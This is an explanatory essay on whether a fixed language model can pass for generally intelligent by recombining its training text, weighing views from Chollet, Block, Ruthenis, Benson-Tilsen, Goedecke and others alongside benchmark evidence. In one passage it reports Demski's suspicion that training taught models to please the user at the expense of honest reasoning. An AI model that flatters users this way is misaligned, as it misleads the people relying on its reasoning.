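# Whether a fixed language model can pass for generally intelligent by recombining existing text

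## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. Such programs, including ChatGPT, can write letters, summaries and working software on request. Some researchers see this as a sign of general intelligence, while others attribute it to the enormous quantity of human writing the models are trained on, which already contains most of what anyone is likely to ask for.

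Suppose a dental nurse who wants to change careers asks a model for a cover letter to a bell foundry with an apprenticeship open. The model writes a good letter that links the nurse's steady hands and years of working to fine tolerances with moulding and tuning a bell. Quite possibly nobody had ever written that letter, but people have published thousands of cover letters, along with advice on changing careers, accounts of dental nursing and articles on bell casting. The letter alone cannot show whether the model can cope with something unfamiliar or only succeeded because all the parts were already available.

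### How a model learns, and what stays fixed

Inside the program is a neural network, a web of simple arithmetic units with a great many connections between them. Each connection carries a number, its *weight*. Training adjusts the weights, and they hold what the model has learned. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, the network works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each point in a text it computes

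P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of every possible next token given all the tokens before it. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that really does come next in some document, then shifts the weights slightly so that the real token would have scored higher. It repeats this across a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. To write something of its own, the finished model picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the passage and runs again on the longer passage.

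*Training text* here means the human-written documents that a model learns to predict in this first and largest stage. After this stage, the model continues documents well but follows instructions badly, so developers train it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers. They also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes its own attempts at a task and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

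Language models are usually *fixed* (also called static or frozen), which means their weights do not change after training. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, points out that developers change the weights in big chunks before release, and that praising a model during a chat does not change them. The *context*, which is the text a model can read while it answers, does change from one request to the next. It includes the nurse's request, any documents she pastes in, and the letter so far.

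*In-context learning* is doing a task better because of examples or instructions in the context. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel gave the example of Google's Gemini 1.5, which could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers once it had a grammar book and a dictionary of that language in its context. In-context learning doesn't change the model's weights, and the improvement is lost when the context is removed. *Continual learning* is a lasting gain of knowledge and skill during use, with each gain building on earlier ones. A fixed model cannot store such gains in its weights, though people disagree about how much that rules out.

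### The coverage argument

In the coverage argument, *coverage* is the share of tasks for which the training text contains a solution or a close variant of one. *Recombination* means producing an output by joining or adapting parts of the training text.

1. People have already done nearly every task that anyone sets a language model, and have written up close variants of it.
2. A model that has trained on those texts can return them or recombine them.
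3. Returning and recombining them takes no ability to handle what is new.
4. So success on such tasks, however wide, does not show general intelligence, in the sense of an ability to handle tasks one was not prepared for.

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an online essay from 2024, clearly states the suspicion behind these steps. Models at the time failed at planning puzzles that people find fairly easy, and the essay's author wondered whether their successes elsewhere were "simple extensions of examples they've seen" in training. The author later added a note saying that OpenAI's o1-preview model did much better on those puzzles, and that this should move readers significantly towards thinking that language models can reason generally. The evidence that prompted the suspicion is therefore out of date, but the steps never relied on models failing at anything, so better puzzle scores do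 not refute them.

A philosophical precursor of the argument appears in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which asks the reader to imagine the vast but finite set of exchanges that two people could type in an hour. A team of programmers records the exchanges in which one party's replies all make sense. The machine only searches these records. Given an opening sentence, it finds the exchanges that begin that way, chooses one at random and types the next line. Each time the person replies, it searches again for exchanges that match the whole conversation so far. It could keep up a conversation for the full hour, but Block judged that it had "the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies comes from the programmers. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

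No real model works like that. According to *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), the information capacity of space-time is too small for a machine that relied purely on memorised answers to pass a conversational test longer than a few seconds. Millière and Buckner add that language models memorise some passages word for word, but only to a limited extent, and that they also produce text found nowhere in their training data. The nurse's letter is probably a small example of such text. So the coverage argument has to rest mainly on recombination and only slightly on plain retrieval.

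That makes the third step harder to defend. Looking up a row in a table takes no intelligence. Adapting parts covers a much wider range of tasks, from changing the name at the top of a form letter to working out which habits of a dental surgery would impress a bell founder, and it isn't obvious that all of them can be done without intelligence. The term "close variant" is similarly broad. When Patel raised the case of the rare language, his guest, the AI researcher François Chollet, assumed that the model was reusing a suitable template from its training text. It may have been, but if any success can be attributed to a template that nobody has identified, no success could ever count against the argument. A fair test has to define "close variant" before the model answers.

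### What the four steps leave open

A little algebra shows how modest the conclusion is. Suppose a set of tasks has coverage *c*. Let *a* be the model's success rate on the covered tasks and *b* its success rate on the rest. Its overall score is then

S = c·a + (1 − c)·b.

Suppose, for illustration, that coverage is 98% and the success rate on covered tasks is 95%. A model that fails every uncovered task would then score 93.1% overall, while one that solves 90% of them would score 94.9%. The two models would be very different, but a few grading errors could hide the gap between their scores. When coverage is high, the overall score therefore gives almost no information about *b*, the success rate on uncovered tasks.

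If a model could have passed a test by recombining existing text, its score is not evidence of the ability being tested, but neither does it show that the model lacks that ability. A student who had the exam questions in advance may still know the subject. Millière and Buckner warn against a related mistake, the redescription fallacy, which is to conclude that a model only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason, because developers trained it to predict tokens. Training a model to predict text might produce a store of templates or general methods, and we can't tell which from the training goal alone. Block's argument doesn't show that the model lacks the ability either. He rules out one kind of inner processing as intelligent, but grants that a machine with its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own.

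The philosopher Tim Maudlin came close to the stronger claim in a 2026 discussion. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) had answered yes for current language models, largely because of what the models can do. Maudlin replied in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that a large enough lookup table would also give the right outputs, so it matters how a system arrived at its answers, just as it matters whether a person answering questions has a phone hidden under the desk. This is a good reason not to infer intelligence from output alone. But he then treated language models as proof that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the visible universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Settling it requires evidence about what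 happens inside them.

The four steps also don't show that the model will fail on new tasks, though critics often conflate that claim with what the steps do show. In a University of California article about the essay by Chen and colleagues, Erika Johnson describes the objection that language models merely recombine patterns from their training data "and therefore must fail on truly new problems". That conclusion requires two more premises, that the model can only recombine and that recombination never solves a new problem. The four steps support neither, since they concern only tasks that the training text covers. Even when a model does fail, it may not lack the skill being tested. Millière and Buckner note that a model may fail because of something incidental to that skill, much as a person might misread a badly worded question.

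It would help to test the model on a *new task*, one with no solution or close variant in the training text. Nobody can read trillions of words to check, so the makers of each test have to explain how they made sure its tasks were new. The usual problem is *contamination*, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. One way to avoid it is to write fresh problems. Another is to train an *old-text model* (its makers say "vintage") only on text from before a chosen date, then test it on what people worked out afterwards.

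### How present systems depart from the picture

The argument assumes a fixed model that has learned from existing human text and answers from its weights. Current systems differ from this in several ways, and reinforcement learning is perhaps the biggest problem for the argument. *Large language models are general but not that general* describes how developers build simulated environments, or "RL gyms", where a model repeatedly practises a narrow set of tasks, such as using a web browser. Some of what the model learns this way may match no human document, because it came from the model's own attempts. This weakens the claim that a model can only reproduce what people wrote. But a task that closely resembles one from the gym is hardly new to the model, even if no human ever wrote it up, so a strict test of whether a task is new has to consider the practice environments as well as the training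 text.

Many systems also write out long reasoning before they answer. Each line becomes part of the context for the next, and Millière and Buckner report that this lets models solve problems with many dependent steps that a single pass through the network cannot handle. A series of familiar steps can lead to a conclusion that appears in no existing document. However, they caution against taking the written steps at face value. In some experiments, the logic of the steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was right, and models could even do better after training on nonsensical steps.

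When a language model uses tools, it is less clear what is being tested. A model with web search can read a page published recently, perhaps last week, and a model that can run code can write a small program to compute an answer. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* cites Ryan Greenblatt's very good results on a set of visual puzzles, which he got in 2024 by pairing OpenAI's GPT-4o with a Python interpreter. Such results measure the model and the interpreter together, so a claim about the model alone has to be tested without tools.

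Saved notes do something similar for memory. A system can store what happened in one session and load it into the context of the next. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that, however sophisticated such arrangements become, "the model itself stays frozen" and everything that persists lies outside the weights. *When Memories Get Good* argues that context and saved memory can replace weight changes for most practical purposes. Saved notes appeal partly because updating weights during use usually causes catastrophic forgetting, in which new training wipes out old skills.

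### Two senses of general intelligence

This report has so far used "general intelligence" to mean the ability to handle tasks one was not prepared for, but many people use the term differently. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort the competing definitions partly by whether they concern what a system can already do or what it can learn to do.

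The first sense is breadth of skill. Chen and colleagues use it when they look for competence in mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, with real depth in each. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, describes a five-level scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel whose top level is a system that can perform the full range of human cognitive tasks. The survey also reports that Morris and colleagues, after reviewing nine definitions in 2023, decided that performance matters and the process behind it does not. Anyone who agrees can accept the first three steps of the coverage argument and reject the fourth, because on their view a system that succeeds at nearly everything is generally intelligent wherever its answers came from. But Morris and colleagues also expect a general system to be able to learn new skills, which brings in the other sense.

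The other sense is the ability to adapt, which Chollet insists on when he separates intelligence from skill. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) judges that making models larger has greatly widened the range of tasks they can handle but has had mixed success in getting them to adapt without human help, since somebody still has to choose the prompt or arrange further training. Goldfeder and colleagues find definitions based on adaptation more practical because one can measure how fast a system learns a new task, whereas testing whether it can do everything would take an endless list of tests. They also deny that people are general in any strong sense, and argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans. If they are right, adaptability comes in degrees, and a model that fails on some new tasks may still be adaptable to some extent.

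A model can count as generally intelligent in one sense but not the other. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which it divides into ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 57 out of 100. It got nine points for general knowledge and seven for on-the-spot reasoning, the ability to solve problems that existing habits and schemas can't solve alone. GPT-4, from 2023, scored zero for that ability. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning new information. The gain in on-the-spot reasoning may be a gain in adaptability, but the researchers based their tests on established human ones, which people have been writing about for decades.

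## The view that wide coverage passes for intelligence

François Chollet has probably made this case more fully than anyone, and he bases it on a distinction between intelligence and skill. In his June 2024 interview with Patel, he described a language model as an "interpolative memory", a store that can return blends of what went into it as well as the items themselves. More training text makes the store bigger and the model useful for more tasks. Chollet readily called that an increase in skill, but he doesn't think any amount of skill adds up to general intelligence, because there is no end to the skills somebody might need, and intelligence is what lets a person master the next one quickly from very little data.

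### Fetching a method and composing one

Chollet pictures the store as a bank of small programs, meaning methods for getting from a problem to its answer, whether or not they are written in computer code. He said people use the word "reasoning" for two different things. The first is recognising a familiar kind of problem, retrieving the matching program from memory and running it with the new numbers. The second is building a new program on the spot from pieces of others, because no stored program fits. Chollet thinks the second is far harder, and in 2024 he thought language models could hardly do it.

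Patel tried the distinction out on a question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which models already scored about 95%. A class has 30 students. One-fifth are 12 years old, one-third are 13 and one-tenth are 11. How many are some other age? Anyone who has done a page of these has a template ready, which is to multiply the total by whatever is left after subtracting the fractions from one:

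30 × (1 − 1/5 − 1/3 − 1/10) = 30 × 11/30 = 11.

Someone who can find a fraction of a number but has never met a problem of this kind has to work out the answer. A fifth of 30 is 6, a third is 10 and a tenth is 3. Before adding these, the solver has to notice that the groups can't overlap, because nobody is two ages at once. The groups total 19 students, so the answer is the remaining 11.

Both routes end at 11, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the solver took. This is why Chollet called GSM8K a memorisation benchmark, since a finite stock of reasoning patterns is enough to pass it. One way to tell the routes apart is to change the problem so that the template gives the wrong answer. Suppose a fifth of the class play the violin, a third play football and a tenth do both. How many do neither? The template still gives 11, but the right answer is 30 − (6 + 10 − 3) = 17, because the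 three students who do both are already in the other two groups. A solver who understood why it was safe to add the age groups should spot the difference. But textbooks are full of overlap problems too, so a model that answers 17 may just have a second template.

Chollet gave the example of the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said models could handle it when the shift was three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed when it was nine. The method is the same for any shift, so such a failure would suggest that the model had stored particular cases. His claim was about the models of 2024 and may well be false of later ones.

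He claims only that people can do more than retrieve what they have memorised, not that they compose everything from scratch. By his account, children memorise addition as a program, most of what anyone learns at school is memorisation, and even a mathematician proving a theorem relies on the structure of earlier proofs. Composing also depends on memory, because it needs pieces to combine.

### A world that stays still

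Patel asked why anyone should care how a model copes with the unfamiliar if its training covers everything. Chollet conceded that nobody would need intelligence in a static and predictable world. Many insects get by on behaviour that evolution has fixed in their nervous systems, and in such a world evolution would have done the same for us. He compared intelligence to finding a route across a map that is partly hidden and partly out of date. If the map were complete and never changed, a traveller could memorise every route in advance.

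The real world does change, and this would pull apart the two imaginary models that scored almost the same at 98% coverage, one of them failing every uncovered task and the other solving 90%. Suppose that each year 5% of the covered tasks give way to tasks that nobody has written up, and that nobody retrains either model. After five years coverage has fallen to

0.98 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 76%,

and the scores are about 72% and 94%. The figures are invented, but they show why Chollet thinks that change exposes a model that can only fetch. They also show how to hide the weakness, which is to retrain the model often on what people have since written. Chollet could fairly reply that in that case the people did the adapting.

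How much this matters in practice depends on how quickly the work changes. Chollet guessed that memory alone might be enough to automate many static jobs, but not programming, because programmers constantly deal with novelty. If a model were hired as a programmer, he said, its limits would show "probably on the first day". But the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on a benchmark that Chollet designed, reports wide recognition by April 2026 that AI agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. Either programming contained less novelty than he had supposed, or models had learned to handle more of it. The paper mostly favors the second explanation, for reasons discussed below.

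### Scattered points

Chollet's account explains how a model might succeed without intelligence, but not why so many people who use models every day become convinced that the models are intelligent. Thane Ruthenis (2025) offers an explanation in *A Bear Case*, an essay arguing that language models will not lead to general intelligence.

Ruthenis rejects the common defence of models' jagged abilities, which is that human abilities are jagged too. He argues that a person is good at some fields and poor at others, whereas a model may do one task superbly and fail at a very similar one in the same field, even if any human who could do the first could do the second. He therefore pictures a model's competence as scattered points, each with a small neighbourhood around it, where the points are the problems whose solutions are in the training text. He allows that models generalise somewhat beyond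 these problems, but far less than people imagine.

Ruthenis thinks people overrate the model because we have "a very poor grasp" of which solutions the training text contains. The dental nurse who gets a good letter to a bell foundry doesn't know how many career-changers' letters the model trained on, or how many of them were about steady hands. Her request felt original to her, so the letter does too. This is a plausible account of how users might be misled, but it isn't yet evidence that they are, since Ruthenis can't read the training text either.

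He also thinks users supply some of the intelligence they see in a model. When a model offers vague or branching ideas, a knowledgeable reader picks out the sensible interpretation and the promising direction, then credits the model with the choice. The reader steers very little, but in his view that steering is the part that needs intelligence.

Robin Hanson, an economist, observed in his 2017 blog post *Better Babblers* that his typical student learned which words go together and which combinations sound good, but not the structure of the ideas underneath. Students usually got an exam question wrong if the right answer went against those associations. He called this babbling and thought that a lot of ordinary human conversation was no deeper. In 2019 Sarah Constantin applied the idea to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Its passages seemed fine to her when she skimmed them, and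 she noticed the contradictions only when she read carefully. She concluded that people who are not concentrating are not acting as general intelligences, and that a machine can pass among them. Leading models now rarely make GPT-2's kind of mistake, so careful reading catches much less than it did. Hanson's kind of exam question is still a good test, because someone relying on familiar associations would get it wrong.

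Ruthenis expected long tasks to provide such cases, because their details pile up until the task no longer resembles any template the model started with. He thought this was why software agents broke down in complicated programs, and he said larger templates would only let a model "fool people for longer". That was a reasonable reading of the agents of early 2025, but it has not held up well. A year later, *ARC-AGI-3* counted coding agents among the clear successes of the new models.

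### The part of thinking that nobody writes down

The coverage argument concerns the solutions people have published, but the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen asks about the thinking that produced them. He thinks general intelligence is probably further off than the AI companies say, and in July 2025 he debated the subject with Abram Demski, another researcher, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Demski gave roughly even odds of a general intelligence that can improve itself without limit by 2029. Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the companies' current work would lead to general intelligence by 2030 at under 4%.

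The difference between copying an idea and originating it is central to his case. Someone who works out a known result alone has originated it, even though it isn't new to the world. He argues that children mostly form the concept of a chair for themselves and attach the word to it afterwards, whereas language models get the concept from people who already have it. He thinks the ability to originate ideas is what matters, and he doesn't think success at a wider range of tasks is much evidence of it.

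He also has a reason to doubt that training on text could supply this ability. Mathematicians publish a cleaned-up proof and leave out the false starts and the half-formed combinations they quickly dropped. A few, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, tried to describe how discovery works, but even they could report only a little of it. If he is right, the training text may contain millions of discoveries but little about the methods of thinking that produced them.

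Reinforcement learning provides some of what is missing, since the model's own attempts include dead ends that no mathematician had to write down. But, as Demski explained, it relies on tasks whose answers developers can grade precisely, so it helps much less with inventing a new concept than with proving a stated theorem.

Benson-Tilsen's other argument is about how to respond to an impressive performance. When a model does something that seemed to require general intelligence, people raise their estimate of the model. He thinks they should also lower their estimate of how much intelligence the task required, and he calls this the "missing update". A small calculation makes the point. Suppose an observer gives a 10% chance that a model is generally intelligent and, independently, a 20% chance that good conversation is easy enough for templates. Let a generally intelligent model converse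 well 90% of the time. Let a template model do so 90% of the time if conversation is easy, but only 1% of the time if it is hard. The chance of a good conversation is then

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.259.

After seeing one, the observer should raise the probability of general intelligence from 10% to about 35%, and the probability that conversation is easy from 20% to about 69%. An observer who had ruled out the easy explanation would raise the probability of general intelligence to 91%. Demski largely accepted the point, and said he too had once expected this level of conversation to come with much more real understanding. The argument doesn't justify ignoring success, because the odds of general intelligence still more than triple in the example.

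One exchange between them shows why such disagreements are hard to settle. Demski cited an experiment in which researchers trained a language model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The model could sometimes write out the function's code, even though no document had identified the function. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model already had the ingredients and had merely attached a label to them, which he didn't think was the important part. He may be right, but unless someone says beforehand what the important part would look like, the same objection could be raised against almost any result.

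### What would change their minds

Chollet, the most specific, told Patel that he would need to see a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the fly to tasks that were truly new relative to its training data. In his ARC puzzles, the solver works out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. He said that a language model that scored 80% on them, without having been trained to anticipate the test, would "quite possibly" be on the road to general intelligence.

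A model reached that score within six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives a score of 87.5% for an early version of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. It is less clear whether o3 met Chollet's condition, because OpenAI had trained it on most of the public practice puzzles and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Chollet still changed his mind, at least partly. He wrote that older models could only "memorize, fetch, apply", whereas o3 could recombine what it knew when given a new task. He still didn't think it was generally intelligent. He suggested that we would know such a system had arrived when nobody could devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. In January 2025, Chollet said that passing the first ARC test meant a system had something that "isn't pure memorized skill",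 a remark Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog.

In 2026 Chollet still uses the word "coverage", but for a different purpose. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say that current methods can reliably automate a kind of task when the training text contains enough knowledge of the field and there is a way to check answers. They cite gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example, and accept that AI has begun to produce new scientific results in well-covered fields. But they maintain that the reasoning of current models is still tied to their knowledge in a way that human reasoning is not. *ARC-AGI-3* repeats this, and adds that models without step-by-step reasoning are still limited to retrieving and blending patterns from their training data.

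This is a much weaker claim than the one he made in 2024. A field can be familiar while a particular problem in it is new. A model that proved a theorem with no close variant in its training text would have refuted the 2024 claim that models only fetch, but it would fit the 2026 version if the text contained enough of the surrounding mathematics. The contrast with people is also less sharp than he and his colleagues suggest. A lawyer who has never studied topology can't do topology either, but could learn it, probably from far fewer examples than a model needs. The revision doesn't change Chollet's argument about this kind of efficient learning.

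Ruthenis did not expect the methods of the time to "solve" mathematics, but he wrote that if they did, he had no idea how to estimate the consequences, and that such a success might invalidate the rest of his predictions. In September 2025, in a comment under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he was more sure than ever that language models would not scale to general intelligence, though he still left roughly a 20% chance that they would transform the world or do something more drastic. Since then AI has solved a series of open problems. Fortune (2026) reported that an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026.

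That is not the whole of mathematics, so it doesn't strictly trigger the exception. Ruthenis has in any case narrowed the exception. He later argued that models could automate formal mathematics without being generally intelligent, because they can hold more in view than a person can and draw on many obscure theorems and tricks. He doubts that they could invent a field such as information theory. His reason for the change may be a good one, but an outcome that might once have overturned his predictions now fits the most pessimistic of them.

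For Benson-Tilsen, the question is whether the training text captures the basic methods of thought well enough for a model to learn them. He has also said that he would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began using new concepts from a model's reasoning in their own theories, which would be easier to observe. He gives much less weight to a proof of a previously unproved result. Having its concepts adopted this way is a harder test for a model than Ruthenis's original one, but one can at least imagine either outcome.

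### Deciding beforehand what counts as a close variant

One commenter complained that Ruthenis's tests in *A Bear Case* amounted to saying he would change his mind once language models were already generally intelligent, and asked for some serious intermediate steps. Another defended the tests, arguing that chess had once seemed to require general intelligence but turned out not to, so any test still worth using would have to be close to general intelligence itself. The defender admitted that we might therefore get no warning until the last moment.

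The complaint raises the same problem as before, that holders of the view can explain away any success by appealing to a template they haven't identified. Their opponents can explain away failures in a similar way. When models gave Demski faulty proofs, he suspected that training had taught them to please the user at the expense of honest reasoning, so he could deny that the failures showed a lack of ability.

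*ARC-AGI-3* contains one attempt to define a close variant in advance. Its makers wanted every game in their benchmark to differ from the others, so they compared the lengths of the programs that solve them. If one program can play both game A and game B, and it is at least 50% shorter than separate programs for the two laid end to end, they treat the games as too alike. In symbols, with L for length, two games are variants when

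L(A and B) ≤ ½ × [L(A) + L(B)].

The rule's great merit is that nobody can adjust it after seeing a score, but it sets the bar for likeness very high. Suppose two games each need 100 lines of code and share 80 of them. A program for both needs 80 + 20 + 20 = 120 lines, which is over the limit of 100, so the rule treats the games as distinct even though they share most of their logic. If L is the length of the shortest possible program, the rule can treat two games as alike only when a single shortest program solves both, because a program for both can never be shorter than the shortest program for either one. The rule also compares games with one another, whereas the coverage view needs a comparison with trillions of words of training text.

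A graded measure would be more useful than a yes-or-no rule, and Chollet's cipher example suggests how one might work. The shift of nine is no harder than the shift of three, but it is rarer in the training text, so any drop in accuracy between them would be a sign of stored cases. Ruthenis's pairs of similar tasks would also work if somebody chose the pairs in advance and checked that people who can do one task can do the other. On the coverage view, a model's accuracy should fall as tasks get further from the training text, even when they get no harder for people. If accuracy instead depends on how hard the tasks are for people, that would be evidence against the view.

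A model's output sometimes shows what was in its training data. When Chollet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC puzzles, they gave it grids of plain numbers and didn't mention ARC or any colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. This is much better evidence than an appeal to some unknown document, because it identifies the source. The researchers concluded that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training data, but they couldn't determine how much of its score came from that.

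## The view that recombining old material is what intelligence does

Suppose critics could trace each part of every answer to something in the training data, as Chollet and his colleagues did for Gemini's colour names. Some people would still not count this against the model. One reason they give is that human ideas come about in the same way, so a complaint about recombination would apply to people too. Another is that a model with everything it needs in its training text will get the work done, and how it does so hardly matters. People often treat these two claims as one, but either could be true without the other. A model that only recombines might do most office work even if human thought involves much more than recombination. It could also be much worse at recombining than people are, even if human thought is nothing else.

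### People recombine too

In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, Sean Goedecke responds to the argument that a model can at best reshuffle what people have already thought, because it only predicts likely tokens from tokens it has seen. He agrees that models reshuffle old ideas but denies that this is a limitation. People get new ideas by "shuffling and recombining ideas they've already had", he writes, and he can't have an idea entirely separate from everything he has read or experienced. To him, people who disagree seem to be treating inspiration as supernatural.

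If Goedecke is right that people handle new things by recombining old material, then the third step of the coverage argument, that recombining takes no ability to handle what is new, is doubtful. But he hasn't shown that models recombine as well as people do, and recombining alone isn't enough for intelligence, since a kaleidoscope recombines bits of coloured glass without having ideas.

Goedecke noticed a version of this difficulty. A model knows more fields than any polymath, so if recombining were enough, models should have had many new ideas. Writing in the days of OpenAI's o3, he could find no notable ones. Models have since produced some, such as the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, but his point about credit still matters. Some systems pair a model with an automatic checker, and a random number generator attached to a test for primes would also find new primes without being clever.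 Part of the intelligence in a discovery may lie in sorting good combinations from bad ones, so it matters whether the model or something else did the sorting.

The blogger Andy Masley (2025), in *AI can obviously create new knowledge*, defends recombination more cautiously. He asked Anthropic's model Claude how many restaurant avocado toasts would equal the cost of renovating Union Station in Washington. Claude answered roughly half a billion and gave sources. Probably nobody had believed that before, so it was new knowledge under Masley's definition of knowledge as justified true belief. It also took very little effort, and Masley admits that two web searches would have produced it.

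Masley concedes that he finds it hard to imagine a model inventing negative numbers if its training text contained no hint of them, and he thinks models may be unable to form radically new concepts. So he doesn't claim that people only recombine old material, and his example suggests that they sometimes do more. A commenter on his post disagreed, arguing that people worked out negative numbers piece by piece over a long time, and that Einstein and Jackson Pollock had antecedents too. Most inventions probably do have antecedents, but that doesn't show that they only rearranged earlier ideas.

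Chollet partly accepts this view. He told Patel that interpolation "can absolutely be creative". Patel passed on a suggestion from an earlier guest, Trenton Bricken, that intelligence might just be memory with associations at many levels. On Bricken's account, Sherlock Holmes needs only a few clues because he has learned high-level associations. Chollet replied that it was a matter of degree, and that a memory which generalises only to nearby cases won't be very adaptable. By this point they agreed that people use memory and that models generalise somewhat, but were arguing about how far the models generalise.

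### Whether it matters if the training covers everything

Patel drew on the claim about practical value when he asked Chollet why unfamiliar tasks should matter if a model's training covers everything. He later asked whether people would still call it memorisation if models had replaced every programmer and were writing a trillion dollars' worth of code. Chollet argued that the world keeps changing. He also argued that the space of possible tasks is infinite, so a model trained on millions of them has seen "zero percent" of it.

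The point about infinity is weaker than it sounds. A child who has practised a few hundred addition sums has seen zero percent of the infinitely many possible ones, but the method she learned works for the others. The point about change is stronger, although some changes are much harder for a fixed model to handle than others. If a government raises a tax from 20% to 22%, a model that finds the new rate in its context can apply the old method. If the government taxes something nobody has ever taxed, lawyers will argue from the most similar existing taxes, and a model may be able to do that too, well or badly.

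A system can also be out of date and still be intelligent. Block considered the objection that his conversation machine could not discuss the latest events in the Middle East, and replied that a Robinson Crusoe who knew nothing of the last 25 years could still be intelligent. Failing to adjust once somebody told him the news would count against Crusoe's intelligence.

Someone who makes only the practical claim can accept all four steps of the coverage argument. They think the model is useful whether or not anyone calls it intelligent, and they only need to worry about how often something will come up that its training doesn't cover.

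### Ideas that no recombination could reach

Jeffrey Heninger, who doubts that an ordinary computer can ever have general intelligence, argues in *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas* (2024) that people have a kind of creativity neural networks lack. In linear algebra, the span of a set of vectors is everything one can make by scaling and adding them. Heninger uses the word for every possible recombination of a set of ideas and their parts. He claims that people can add ideas from outside the span, while neural networks can excel at recombination but never go beyond it. He would be surprised if, by 2050, a model trained to prove theorems in Euclid's geometry invented hyperbolic geometry, or one trained only on photographs and naturalistic art invented cubism.

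Heninger's best evidence about people is Nicaraguan Sign Language. Before the late 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another and used a few hundred signs or gestures at home. In 1977 the government opened a school with 40 deaf students, and by 1983 it had 400. The teachers knew no sign language and tried to teach lip-reading, which failed. An American linguist who visited in 1986 found that the children had invented a language, with verb conjugation and some very unusual grammar. He argues that a few hundred children could not have found a grammar in under ten years by trying out gestures at random.

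That seems right, but it doesn't follow that the children went beyond their inputs, because evolution had shaped their brains for language. Heninger counts a neural network's architecture, along with its training data, among the things it recombines, so a fair comparison should also count the inherited structure of a child's brain. With that structure included, nobody can say whether the new grammar lay outside the children's span.

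His argument about networks rests on how they work. Each layer combines numbers from the layer before and passes the result through a simple function, which looks to him like recombination all the way up. The algebra doesn't support this. Everything in the span of two quantities x and y has the form ax + by, and their product xy never has that form. But a system that can square its sums as well as add them can get the product:

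xy = ½ × [(x + y)² − x² − y²].

Applying one simple function, such as squaring, between the additions is enough to produce a result outside the span. Most networks use other functions, but these can approximate the same result. Heninger says that ideas may not behave like vectors, and his conclusion could be true for some other reason, but combining numbers in layers is different from rearranging ideas.

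Heninger acknowledges that chess raises another problem for his view. Chess programs advance the pawn at the edge of the board in the middle of the game more often than grandmasters used to, and grandmasters have since learned the strategy from them. Heninger says this is a recombination of chess moves, not the kind of new strategy he has in mind, because the programs found it by calculating long sequences of moves. By that reasoning, every novel is a recombination of letters. He worries that this makes his claim less interesting, and answers that some sets, such as all the sounds a person can utter, are too large to search. But this answer changes his claim from one about a boundary that networks cannot cross to one about how difficult the search is.

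Heninger doesn't know what gives people their extra ability. The forum post *Good Bings copy, great Bings steal* discusses some possible explanations. Randomness in the brain is a poor one, because models already use random numbers and it is hard to see why the brain's would be better. A more interesting one, according to the post, is that people may be better at extrapolating beyond what they know, while models interpolate between examples. Chollet similarly told Patel that a model is "a big parametric curve" fitted to its data and can generalise only locally.

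What recombination can achieve depends on what the model interpolates between. Blending two cover letters may produce only a muddle, but models don't have to blend whole texts. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe earlier systems that stored words as lists of numbers, in which subtracting "walked" from "walking" and adding "swam" gave a result close to "swimming". The systems had picked up something like the relation between two verb forms and could apply it to another verb. They point out that philosophers in the tradition of David Hume have long thought that sufficiently flexible copying of abstract patterns could be the basis of intelligence and even creativity.

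### Combining, exploring and transforming

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden divided creativity into three kinds, which help identify what recombination might leave out. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) quotes her definitions. Combining produces "unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas", as when the dental nurse's letter connects teeth and bells. Exploring means searching a space of possibilities to find out what it contains and where its limits are, as when a chess player finds a strong opening that nobody has tried. Transforming changes the rules that decide what counts as a possibility. Hyperbolic geometry came from giving up Euclid's rule that a line has exactly one parallel through any point outside it.

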